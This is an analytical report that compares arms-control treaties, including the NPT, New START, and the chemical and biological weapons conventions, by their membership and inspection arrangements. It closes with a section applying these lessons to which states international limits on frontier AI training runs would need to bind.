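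In the mid-1960s American intelligence warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to seek nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive counts only five that have built them since: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. Scholars disagree about how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty contributed to this. The Norwegian analysts Maerli and Lodgaard believe the number would have been much higher without it. Etel Solingen, a political scientist, credits it with some successes but argues that leaders' concern for their political survival at home may have mattered more.

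Neither view isolates the effect of the NPT's unequal inspections, because the treaty arrived together with American alliance guarantees, pressure from nuclear suppliers and the private deals that Verdier describes. The record does show that well over a hundred states will accept inspections for decades even though the most powerful members are exempt. We can't tell from it whether equal inspections would have worked better, because the nuclear-weapon states never offered them.

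Several of the states that mattered most stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and their refusals were linked. Pakistan said it wouldn't sign unless India did. Argentina and Chile held back because Brazil did. Australia nearly stayed out too. Its atomic energy officials were confident they could make a bomb at short notice, and it ratified only in 1973, after a change of government. Nearly all the countries that could not have built a bomb were easy to recruit, but their membership did little to persuade India, which was worried about China.

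South Africa built six nuclear bombs while outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, destroyed them, and joined in 1991 as a non-nuclear state, the only category open to it. The IAEA then had to reconstruct what South Africa had made and check that none of it was missing. Mian and colleagues report that the agency did not conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

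Before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, a State Department analyst warned that a member could lawfully reach "nuclear pregnancy", then withdraw and quickly build a weapon. Article X requires only three months' notice to withdraw. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Iran has stayed in the NPT, but inspections there have largely stopped. By June 2026, its enrichment plants had been closed to inspectors for a year. That month, France, Germany, Britain and the United States said in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the IAEA could not account for 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) also reported that inspectors had been unable to enter the sites affected by the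 war of June 2025. The IAEA's Board had found Iran in breach, also in June 2025. Iran's duty to admit inspectors and the Board's authority to judge its compliance were never in doubt, but the IAEA still depends on the inspected state to let its inspectors in.

### Smaller inspectorates inside the nuclear regime

Euratom kept its inspectors, who check civilian nuclear material in every member state, including France. Euratom membership therefore obliges France to accept a kind of inspection that the NPT does not require of it. Euratom, its non-nuclear members and the IAEA signed a joint agreement in 1973, which took effect in 1977. Under it, Euratom keeps the accounts and carries out its own inspections, and the IAEA independently verifies the results.

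The Soviet objection to Euratom was reasonable, because allies that inspect each other may be lenient or agree to ignore violations. The 1973 agreement addressed this by adding separate IAEA inspections, which a government that distrusts Euratom can rely on. The arrangement supplements the wider system. It gives no evidence that the rest of the world would have accepted Euratom's inspections alone, and the Soviet Union's position in 1967 suggests it would not have.

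Argentina and Brazil were rivals when they built a regional inspectorate. Both had developed enrichment technology outside full IAEA safeguards and had refused to join the NPT. In July 1991 they promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), whose inspectors from each country visit the other's facilities. That December the two states, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that also brought in IAEA inspectors. It took effect in 1994.

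Argentina joined the NPT only in 1995, and Brazil in 1998, but both had already accepted inspections as broad as the treaty's. A government that objects to a global agreement may therefore agree to much the same inspections when its neighbour accepts them on equal terms and helps carry them out.

An inspector from a rival country also has more reason to look hard than one from an ally. But Argentina and Brazil had both returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, and their presidents had been visiting each other's nuclear sites for years before ABACC existed. The agency may have resulted from their reconciliation more than it caused it. Two governments that still feared each other might have refused to admit each other's experts.

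### Antarctica: inspection rights for active members

Twelve states negotiated the Antarctic Treaty in Washington in 1959. They included the United States, the Soviet Union and all seven countries that claimed Antarctic territory. The treaty bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on the continent, along with nuclear explosions of any kind. It is open to every member of the United Nations, and nearly 60 states have joined.

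The Antarctic Treaty's *consultative parties* make its decisions by consensus, while other members may attend the meetings but have no vote. The original twelve members are consultative parties permanently. Another member gains the same status for as long as it conducts "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, for example by setting up a station. By 2025 there were 29 consultative parties.

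Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty also reserves inspection to the consultative parties. Each may appoint observers from among its own nationals, who may inspect any station, installation or equipment in Antarctica at any time, as well as ships and aircraft where they load and unload. Consultative parties may also photograph any area from the air. They carry out inspections themselves rather than through an agency, and they need nobody's permission.

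The other members give up a good deal. If the consultative parties unanimously amend the treaty, a member that fails to ratify the change within two years of its taking effect drops out. Still, a state outside the inspecting group can join it by building a research station, which is also roughly when the state would begin to have something to inspect. The group has more than doubled since 1959 without any change to the treaty. The NPT has no equivalent route, because its privileged category closed on a fixed date.

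The Antarctic Treaty's consultative parties have inspected one another's stations since the 1960s, and no major military breach is known. But the conditions were unusually favourable. No government had an important base there to give up, the climate made military use expensive, and the treaty set aside the territorial disputes. Visits to research stations also reveal few secrets. Antarctica is good evidence that members will leave inspection to a smaller group when it threatens nobody, but poor evidence about activities that governments value and want to hide.

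The Soviet Union's willingness to accept inspection depended heavily on the subject of the agreement. It accepted unlimited inspection in Antarctica in 1959, but four years later it couldn't agree with the United States on even a few visits a year to its own territory.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty: a limit cut to fit the monitoring

Those visits were meant to support a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments of the time couldn't always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to examine suspicious events on site. By early 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union was offering three. Mayhew and colleagues recount that the two sides could not agree on the number, and the talks on a comprehensive ban failed.

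The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then agreed on a smaller ban in Moscow in the summer of 1963. The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. It allows underground tests unless their radioactive debris crosses a border. The treaty has no article on verification, and the parties relied on national technical means, such as sensors that pick up radioactive particles and, later, satellites.

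Three governments wrote the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but any state could join, and more than 120 have. The ban changed nothing for almost all of them because they had no nuclear weapons to test. Few had a worldwide monitoring network, so they depended on what the larger powers chose to tell them. Many national laboratories could measure fallout that drifted across borders, which made this dependence less of a problem.

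The three founders moved their tests underground, where the United States and the Soviet Union went on to conduct most of the tests in their histories. Although the treaty had more than a hundred members, France and China never joined. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

The founders also kept control of amendments, which need a majority of all the parties, including all three original ones. In January 1991 the non-nuclear members used their numbers to convene a conference on extending the ban to underground tests. The United States and Britain opposed the change, which either could have vetoed, and it was not adopted. Countries did not adopt a comprehensive ban until 1996, in a new treaty that has still not entered into force.

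The negotiators removed the part of the ban that needed inspectors, so the ban doesn't show that a treaty with many members can do without them. It probably held among its members because a state that tested in the atmosphere could expect others to notice, whoever did the monitoring.

### The Washington Naval Treaty: nine states at the table, five with limits

Nine states attended the Washington Conference of 1921 and 1922. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, signed a treaty that limited their navies. The other four were Belgium, China, the Netherlands and Portugal.

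The conference divided its work between two committees. Delegates of the five naval powers negotiated the limits on ships, while all nine countries discussed China and the Pacific and signed a separate treaty on China. The other four countries attended mostly for that second subject and didn't help set the ship limits, which didn't bind them. The conference is therefore a less clear case of a wide decision stage and a narrow scope stage than it seems on paper.

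Each of the five powers accepted its own ceiling on the total weight of its *capital ships*, the battleships and battlecruisers that dominated fleets at the time. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Gilligan recommends separate commitments like these, but here each power's ceiling made sense only in relation to its rivals' ceilings.

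The treaty had no inspections. The parties told one another when they laid down a replacement ship and how much it would displace. A secret fleet of battleships was hardly possible, since each took years to build in a shipyard full of workers. It was easier to lie about a ship's weight, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers came out well over the limit of 10,000 tons each. The treaty did not limit how many cruisers a country could build, and the navies began competing in cruisers instead of battleships.

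The limits on capital ships nevertheless held for over a decade. They ended because Japan no longer accepted a lower ceiling than those of the United States and Britain. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and under Article XXIII one party's notice was enough to end the treaty for all five parties two years later. Inspectors could not have kept Japan in the treaty, though they could have exposed the overweight cruisers.

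It helped that the five members were nearly all the states the treaty needed to bind. The Treaty of Versailles set harsher limits on Germany, and the Soviet Union, after years of civil war, was in no condition to build battleships. No outside navy was strong enough to overturn the arrangement in the 1920s, so the treaty can't show how a limit on a few states would fare if an outsider were catching up.

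### The INF Treaty: two negotiators and a growing list of hosts

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had more participants in its later stages than in its first. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it alone and signed it in December 1987. It took effect in June 1988 and required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

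Earlier Soviet-American treaties had relied on national technical means for verification. Mayhew and colleagues describe how the INF Treaty let each side's inspectors visit the other's missile bases, support facilities and destruction sites. But many of the missiles were on allied territory. The American ones were in, or on their way to, Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany, and the Soviet Union had bases in Czechoslovakia and East Germany.

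Inspectors needed these countries' consent to enter. Three days after the main treaty, the United States therefore signed a separate agreement with the five that were its allies, and the Soviet Union made similar arrangements with its two. All seven agreed to let the other superpower's inspectors in, but they got no vote on the limits and no right to inspect anyone.

When the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's two parties, broke up in 1991, sites that the treaty covered lay in six of the new states: Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. The first four took an active part in carrying out the treaty, through its inspections and its commission for disputes. The treaty therefore gained several new participants that had not negotiated it.

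By the middle of 1991 the two sides had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. Inspections continued until 2001, when the treaty's thirteen-year inspection period ended. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, Russia made accusations of its own, and the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019.

The collapse has several compatible explanations. Mayhew and colleagues put much of the blame on both governments' failure to make full use of the treaty's commission before the dispute became public and positions hardened. Inspections had ended years earlier, though they had covered declared sites and might have missed a new missile anyway. The treaty's narrow scope had also become a grievance. China, which the treaty didn't bind, had built many missiles in the forbidden range, and the Congressional Research Service notes the Trump administration's broader complaint that arms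 control did too little to limit other countries.

Hosts such as Belgium and the Netherlands were probably easy to persuade because they had powerful allies and wanted the missiles removed. A neutral country with no stake in the deal could have asked for much more. The INF case still shows that an agreement between two states may need the consent of others that have no say in its terms, if what it limits is on their territory.

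### The treaties compared by stage

None of these agreements gave many states an equal part in writing limits that bound only a few. When an agreement had many members, a small group had usually written the text and kept a veto over changes. The cases therefore provide better evidence on whether many states will accept rules written by a few than on whether a few powerful states will accept rules written by many.

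The effective scope in the table is an estimate. "Monitoring" means observation without a right to enter another state's territory.

| Agreement | Decision stage | Formal scope | Effective scope | Inspected states | Inspecting states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | US and USSR draft; allies and nonaligned states amend; about 35 states can veto changes | Nearly all states, with different duties for five | States able to build a bomb, and nuclear exporters | Non-nuclear members; a few volunteered sites in the other five | All IAEA members through the agency; its Board judges |
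| Euratom safeguards (1957) | Six founding members | All Euratom members | Members with civilian nuclear industries | All members, including France | Euratom's inspectors; the IAEA as well |
| ABACC (1991) | Argentina and Brazil; the IAEA joins the four-party agreement | Argentina and Brazil | The same two | The same two | Each other through ABACC; the IAEA as well |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Twelve founders; now 29 consultative parties | Nearly 60 states | States able to operate in Antarctica | Any state with stations or equipment there | Consultative parties only |
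| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | US, UK and USSR, each with a veto over changes | More than 120 states | At first the three founders; later also other members able to test | None | None; monitoring by states with the equipment |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Five naval powers, at a nine-state conference | The same five | The same five | None | None; the parties exchange information |
| INF Treaty (1987) | US and USSR | US and USSR; Soviet successor states after 1991 | The same states | The parties, plus seven allied host countries | US and USSR; later also some successor states |

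## How have treaties with the same members at every stage fared?

In July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, a two-member treaty to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. Five months later the Soviet Union dissolved. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited more than 3,000 strategic nuclear weapons (those able to reach the continental United States), according to the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*. In May 1992 the three countries signed the Lisbon Protocol with Russia and the United States, making all five countries parties to START I. The three also promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states.

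START I had five members when it took effect in December 1994, and three of them had not negotiated its limits. Those three could also play little part in carrying it out, because the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the JCIC Protocol* allowed any of the four Soviet successor states to authorise another to represent it in the treaty's commission.

Few arms treaties have had exactly the same members at every stage, but some come close. New START, which replaced START I, had the same two members throughout. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention bind nearly every state on the same terms, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would do so if it were in force.

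### Two rivals inspecting each other

START I limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The negotiators assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, so the parties counted missiles instead of counting warheads directly. The inspection rules filled 74 pages. They allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, and inspectors also kept a permanent watch outside missile factories. Mayhew and colleagues name cost as the main reason the two governments let the treaty lapse in 2009 and negotiated one that was cheaper to run.

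New START took effect on 5 February 2011. Its text, the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), allowed each party 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not. Both countries announced that they had met these limits by the February 2018 deadline. The warhead cap was looser than it looks. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that a bomber counted as one warhead although it could carry 16 to 20, and that the treaty did not limit warheads in storage.

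New START also barred both sides from basing the weapons it covered abroad, so inspectors did not need the consent of third countries, whereas inspectors under the INF Treaty had. Britain still had an interest in the terms, because New START banned transfers of these weapons to other countries. The treaty exempted existing cooperation, which protected the American supply of Trident missiles to the British navy.

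Verification started with a shared database of every missile, launcher and bomber that the treaty covered. Each missile and bomber had its own identifying number, and each side told the other when anything in the database moved or changed. Russia, for example, had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so the Americans knew when to point their satellites there. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the two countries exchanged 1,800 notifications in the first year.

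Inspectors then checked the database against what they found on site. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, which the U.S. Department of State's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) divides into ten of Type One and eight of Type Two. On a Type One inspection of a missile base, the inspectors arrived at short notice, chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. Type Two inspections were for sites that held only undeployed systems. Both countries used all 18 inspections in the first year, and by October of the second the Americans had made 14 and the Russians 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*.

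The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which argued for New START, quoted Admiral Mullen, then the senior American military officer, as saying that the treaty allowed almost twice as many inspections per facility as START I. The center's own figures are 18 inspections a year for 35 Russian sites under New START, against 28 a year for 70 sites in four countries under START I. On average, that is one visit per site about every two years instead of every two and a half. Mullen's claim holds only if each Type One inspection is counted as two, on the ground that it gathered what used to take two visits.

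With so few inspections, a small excess of warheads could go undetected for some time. If one missile in ten carried an extra warhead, and inspectors used all ten Type One visits in a year on missiles chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one overloaded missile would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If only one missile in fifty were overloaded, the chance would fall to 18 per cent in a year, though it would reach 64 per cent over five. Such a small excess would have mattered little between countries with well over a thousand deployed warheads each. Mayhew and colleagues point out that countries can tolerate less cheating as arsenals shrink, since hiding a tenth of 100 warheads is far more dangerous than hiding a tenth of 4,000.

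### What reciprocity bought, and what it cost

These rules were intrusive for two countries that aimed their missiles at each other. The two governments could agree on them partly because each wrote every rule knowing that its own bases would face the same inspection. That knowledge also made them cautious. Mayhew and colleagues describe a principle in the inspection protocols that inspectors may do only what the text expressly allows.

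Practice also helped. Anderson and McDonald (2017) argue in *Deter and Downsize* that both militaries learned from thirty years of visits how to admit inspectors without revealing secrets, and that this made it possible to count the warheads on a missile, which both sides would probably have rejected during the Cold War.

The small number of members may also have mattered, because each side revealed its data only to a single rival that already watched its bases by satellite. New START kept the coordinates and site plans from the public unless both parties agreed to release them. Other governments could see the totals but had to trust the two parties about the rest.

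The United States and Russia came closest to giving an international agency the same access in the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, when they worked with the IAEA on ways to check surplus weapons material. Experts developed equipment that could confirm key characteristics of the plutonium without showing inspectors secret measurements. The project lost political support before anyone used the equipment, so it shows that such inspections may be technically possible but doesn't show whether the governments would have allowed them.

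Reciprocity also gave each side an easy way to retaliate. The two governments had agreed to pause inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, but when the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia refused, complaining of obstacles to its own inspectors. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to respect the three limits but stopped sending data and attending the treaty's commission, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the nuclear-risk non-profit NTI. The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors.

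The treaty had only two members, so nobody else had the right to send an inspector. American officials saw no large build-up, but they said in three successive annual reports that they could not confirm Russia was within the warhead limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American assessment that Russia may have exceeded the limit "by a small number" during parts of 2024. Inspectors might have settled the question. An international agency's inspectors might have been shut out too, as the IAEA's have been in Iran, but the IAEA had a board that could find Iran in breach.

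New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which the parties used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits informally for another year. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States had given no formal answer when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

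The war in Ukraine was part of the trouble, but the American government had also come to see a two-member treaty as too narrow. American officials wanted limits that covered Russia's shorter-range weapons and also covered China. According to NTI, the Pentagon estimates that China has just over 600 warheads, nearly three times as many as in 2020, and will have 1,000 by 2030. China's disarmament ambassador declined to join negotiations and said that the two largest nuclear powers should cut their arsenals first.

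The three presidents discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, argues that this is far too little and notes that no negotiations on limits are under way in any format.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention: one set of rules for 193 states

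The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same rules for every member, including the great powers, but far fewer governments negotiated it than joined it. A disarmament conference in Geneva with about forty members negotiated it from 1980 to 1992, while other governments could attend only as observers. The United States and the Soviet Union also negotiated separately with each other, and in June 1990 they agreed to destroy most of their stockpiles and inspect each other's destruction plants.

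A new member has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and industrial sites that handle dangerous chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then check the declarations. Mayhew and colleagues say that routine visits to industry generally number no more than three in ten years, and they attribute this to cost.

Stockpiles needed much closer attention, so inspectors stayed at the destruction plants whenever the plants were operating. Only eight members ever declared chemical weapons. Russia and the United States held more than nine tenths of the roughly 72,000 tonnes declared, so most of the early inspection effort went to those two countries, even though the treaty treats all members alike. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both well after the final deadline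 of 2012. The convention survived the delay, perhaps because inspectors could see that the work was continuing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for members to inspect each other under an agreement of their own. Article IV, paragraph 13 requires the OPCW to try to avoid duplicating that verification. The OPCW limits itself to complementary checks if its Executive Council finds that the members' rules are consistent with the convention, that they give enough assurance of compliance, and that the inspecting states keep the OPCW fully informed. The OPCW may also monitor how the members apply their agreement.

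This clause is the clearest legal model for a treaty in which many states set the norm and a few of them do most of the checking. The other members still have a say through the Council, and the inspecting states must share what they learn. The clause has never been properly tested, because the 1990 Soviet-American agreement never entered into force and the OPCW inspected both countries' stockpiles in full.

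Members elect the 41-seat Executive Council for two-year terms. Each region gets a fixed number of seats and reserves some for its largest chemical producers. No state has a veto, and important decisions need two thirds of the Council, or 28 votes.

The Council has the least power over the convention's most intrusive measure, the *challenge inspection*. Any member may demand one at any site in another member's territory, and the accused state can't refuse. The Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members, 31 of the 41, vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or outside the convention. Anderson and McDonald note that inspectors may watch every exit while they are at the site, so that nobody can smuggle weapons out. The hosts can still protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment or restricting access to some rooms.

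In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one must reveal some of its intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, it embarrasses itself and invites a request in return. Equal rights to inspect may therefore matter less than they appear to, since few members have enough intelligence to identify a suspicious site and none has been willing to make the first request.

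The convention forbids members to trade certain chemicals with non-members, so American chemical companies would have lost sales if the United States had stayed out. They lobbied for ratification, and the United States joined four days before the convention took effect in April 1997. No particular country had to join for the convention to take effect, because it required 65 ratifications from any states. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, joined more than six months later.

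### Syria: a proven breach and few means to punish it

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. American and Russian diplomats agreed in Geneva on a timetable for removing Syria's chemical weapons, and the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Security Council adopted it. The United States and Russia thus made the main decisions within a convention that nearly every state had joined. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries helped to remove and destroy them.

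Chemical attacks continued, and inspectors kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration. A joint UN-OPCW team blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks, including a 2017 sarin attack that killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council. The OPCW's members got around the veto in 2018 by voting to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and its investigators found the Syrian air force responsible for further attacks.

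In 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. That was close to the heaviest penalty they could impose on their own. Harsher measures, such as sanctions binding on all countries, required the Security Council, where Russia protected its ally. New authorities invited inspectors to look for what the old government had hidden, but only after rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

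The convention's members are therefore equal at every stage except enforcement. The OPCW didn't need the great powers' consent to establish who had used chemical weapons, but it couldn't make the guilty government stop. The convention's wide membership did make the finding harder for Syria's defenders to dismiss as one rival's accusation.

### The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban that nobody checks

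The Biological Weapons Convention took about three years to negotiate, far less than the Chemical Weapons Convention. It helped that President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969 and that the negotiators left out inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in Geneva in 1971, as they had with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The convention took effect in 1975 and now has nearly 190 members.

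All members accept the same ban on developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into itself.

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the states that keep its ratification records, yet it expanded its weapons programme after signing. Many of its laboratories belonged to an organisation called Biopreparat, which claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only when the scientists Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek defected, in 1989 and 1992.

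Britain, the United States and Russia then tried to verify compliance with the broad ban among themselves. Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and the three agreed to visit one another's biological sites. They inspected several civilian sites but couldn't agree on access to military laboratories, where suspicion was strongest, and the visits ended within a few years. The failure is a warning for plans that leave inspection to a few capable states, because having only three participants made the visits easy to start but didn't open Russia's military laboratories to inspection.

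From 1995 the wider membership of the Biological Weapons Convention worked on a verification protocol. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose American companies and defence laboratories. Biological weapons bans are hard to verify because much of the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and a small laboratory can hide either. Missile silos are easier to verify because they have no comparable civilian use and satellites can see them.

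### The test ban: working monitors and a missing treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the earlier partial ban allowed. Governments negotiated it at a conference in Geneva between 1994 and 1996. The conference worked by consensus, so India was able to block the text. Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

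A majority could adopt the text, but the treaty can't enter into force until 44 states named in an annex have ratified it. These states took part in the last stage of the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The drafters wanted the ban to take effect only once it bound nearly every state able to break it.

This gave every country on the list a veto. India objected strongly to being on it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed without ratifying. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, which left nine of the 44 required ratifications missing, although more than 170 countries had ratified.

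In Gilligan's bargaining model, a veto like this leads reluctant states to join, but the test ban's holdouts had less to lose by staying out. Most nuclear powers had already stopped testing and have observed informal moratoria since the 1990s, so a holdout gets much of the treaty's benefit without ratifying it.

The signatories started building the monitoring system anyway. In 1996 they set up a provisional organisation in Vienna, which they fund jointly, and they host its stations. Most of the more than 300 planned stations and laboratories around the world are now operating. Seismic instruments detect vibrations in the ground, underwater microphones record sound in the oceans, infrasound sensors detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and other stations sample the air for radioactive particles. Every signatory can use the data, including poor countries that could not have built such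 a network alone.

The system detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. North Korea has not signed the treaty and hosts no monitoring stations, but instruments in other countries can detect the tremors from an underground explosion. Very small explosions may still escape detection, so inspectors would be needed to check for them.

On-site inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't begin until the treaty is in force. Even then, at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve each one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of the executive council objects. Much the same governments negotiated the two treaties within a few years of each other, so the size of the membership can't account for the difference.

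### How much does membership explain?

| Regime | Time to negotiate | Strongest checks in the text | Violations and how they came to light | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I and New START | Nine years with a long break; about one year | Short-notice visits to nuclear bases | Russia openly refused inspections; officials could not confirm a suspected small excess | Each ran its full 15 years; nothing replaced New START |
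| Chemical Weapons Convention | About twelve years | Permanent presence at destruction plants; challenge inspections anywhere | Investigators found that Syria had used chemical weapons | In force since 1997 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | About three years | Complaints to the Security Council | Defectors exposed the Soviet programme | In force since 1975 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Under three years | Worldwide sensors; on-site inspections once in force | Sensors detected North Korea's tests, though it is not a member | Never in force; monitoring continues |

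The number of members poorly predicts how long negotiations took. START I took two governments nine years to negotiate, although the Soviet Union walked out for over a year of that time. New START took about a year because its negotiators could adapt old rules. The chemical weapons ban took longer than the biological weapons ban, largely because it had so many inspections and the biological ban had none.

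Wide membership did not prevent intrusive inspection either. On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors broader access than New START did, because they can be sent anywhere. Mayhew and colleagues suggest a better explanation for differences in access, that governments find it easier to allow inspection of weapons they are eliminating than of weapons they mean to keep. Russia and the United States could let foreigners watch them destroy nerve gas day after day, but they still relied on their missiles, so every inspection had to leave those missiles safe from attack.

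Detection depended mostly on the kind of activity. An underground nuclear test produces a signal that other countries can detect, while a secret laboratory doesn't. Syria's chemical attacks left victims and samples that investigators could use as evidence. Wide membership helped in one respect, by providing sites for sensors and sharing the cost of a worldwide network that two countries could hardly have built on the same terms.

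Membership matters most clearly after a state stops cooperating. Syria repeatedly broke the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the other members kept inspecting one another and destroying their stockpiles. When Russia stopped cooperating under New START, inspections ended altogether. New START's 2026 expiry date only partly explains its end, since the INF Treaty had no expiry date and also ended when one of its two original members withdrew.

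## Which states would limits on frontier AI training have to bind?

New START needed only two members because the United States and Russia owned about 90% of the world's nuclear warheads. The United States and China similarly dominate frontier AI, but their position is less secure because other countries can buy chips far more easily than warheads.

### Where the chips and the developers are

Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which summarises a research group's work on customs records and chip production. The American share of new computing power rose from a little over 60 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024 to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that relays the same data.

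Other counts give China more. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, puts the United States at 75 per cent, China at 15 and the European Union below 5. Analysts disagree about China partly because its companies also use smuggled chips and rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates a total equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s (Nvidia chips that analysts use as a unit), but gives this figure as accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

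The five largest AI data centres in Epoch AI's database are all American. The biggest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1,475,000 H100s. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

The leading developers are in the same two countries, the United States and China. Poleg, using Epoch AI's list of notable models, finds that these countries account for nearly all the computation that went into frontier models. A student essay, China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), estimates that perhaps two dozen organisations are at the true frontier, which would make them easy for two governments to supervise.

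China's best models are roughly half a year behind America's. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses a gap of about seven months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate of 6.5 months by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Its analysts estimated that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in computation should give it a 13-month lead. They think Chinese developers recover half of that by *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

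Developers outside the United States and China are further behind, though nobody has measured the gap well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years.

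### Who could exceed a threshold today

A training run at a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, on the earlier assumption that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of full speed. Those chips equal 2 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Huawei's Horinger site could finish the run in about five weeks if its chips work together as well as Nvidia's do.

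Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. A country therefore needs less than 0.2 per cent of them to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, provided it can use them together for 100 days. Epoch AI calls the roles of Germany, Japan and France in large AI clusters "marginal", but a country with a marginal share of the world's chips can still have enough for a training run of this size.

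Malaysia almost certainly has enough computing power for a forbidden training run. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and Batam, in Indonesia, with far more in Johor than in Batam. The tenants are probably Chinese. Malaysia has no leading AI developer of its own, so a list of countries based on who has the best AI companies would omit it, even though a forbidden run could take place there.

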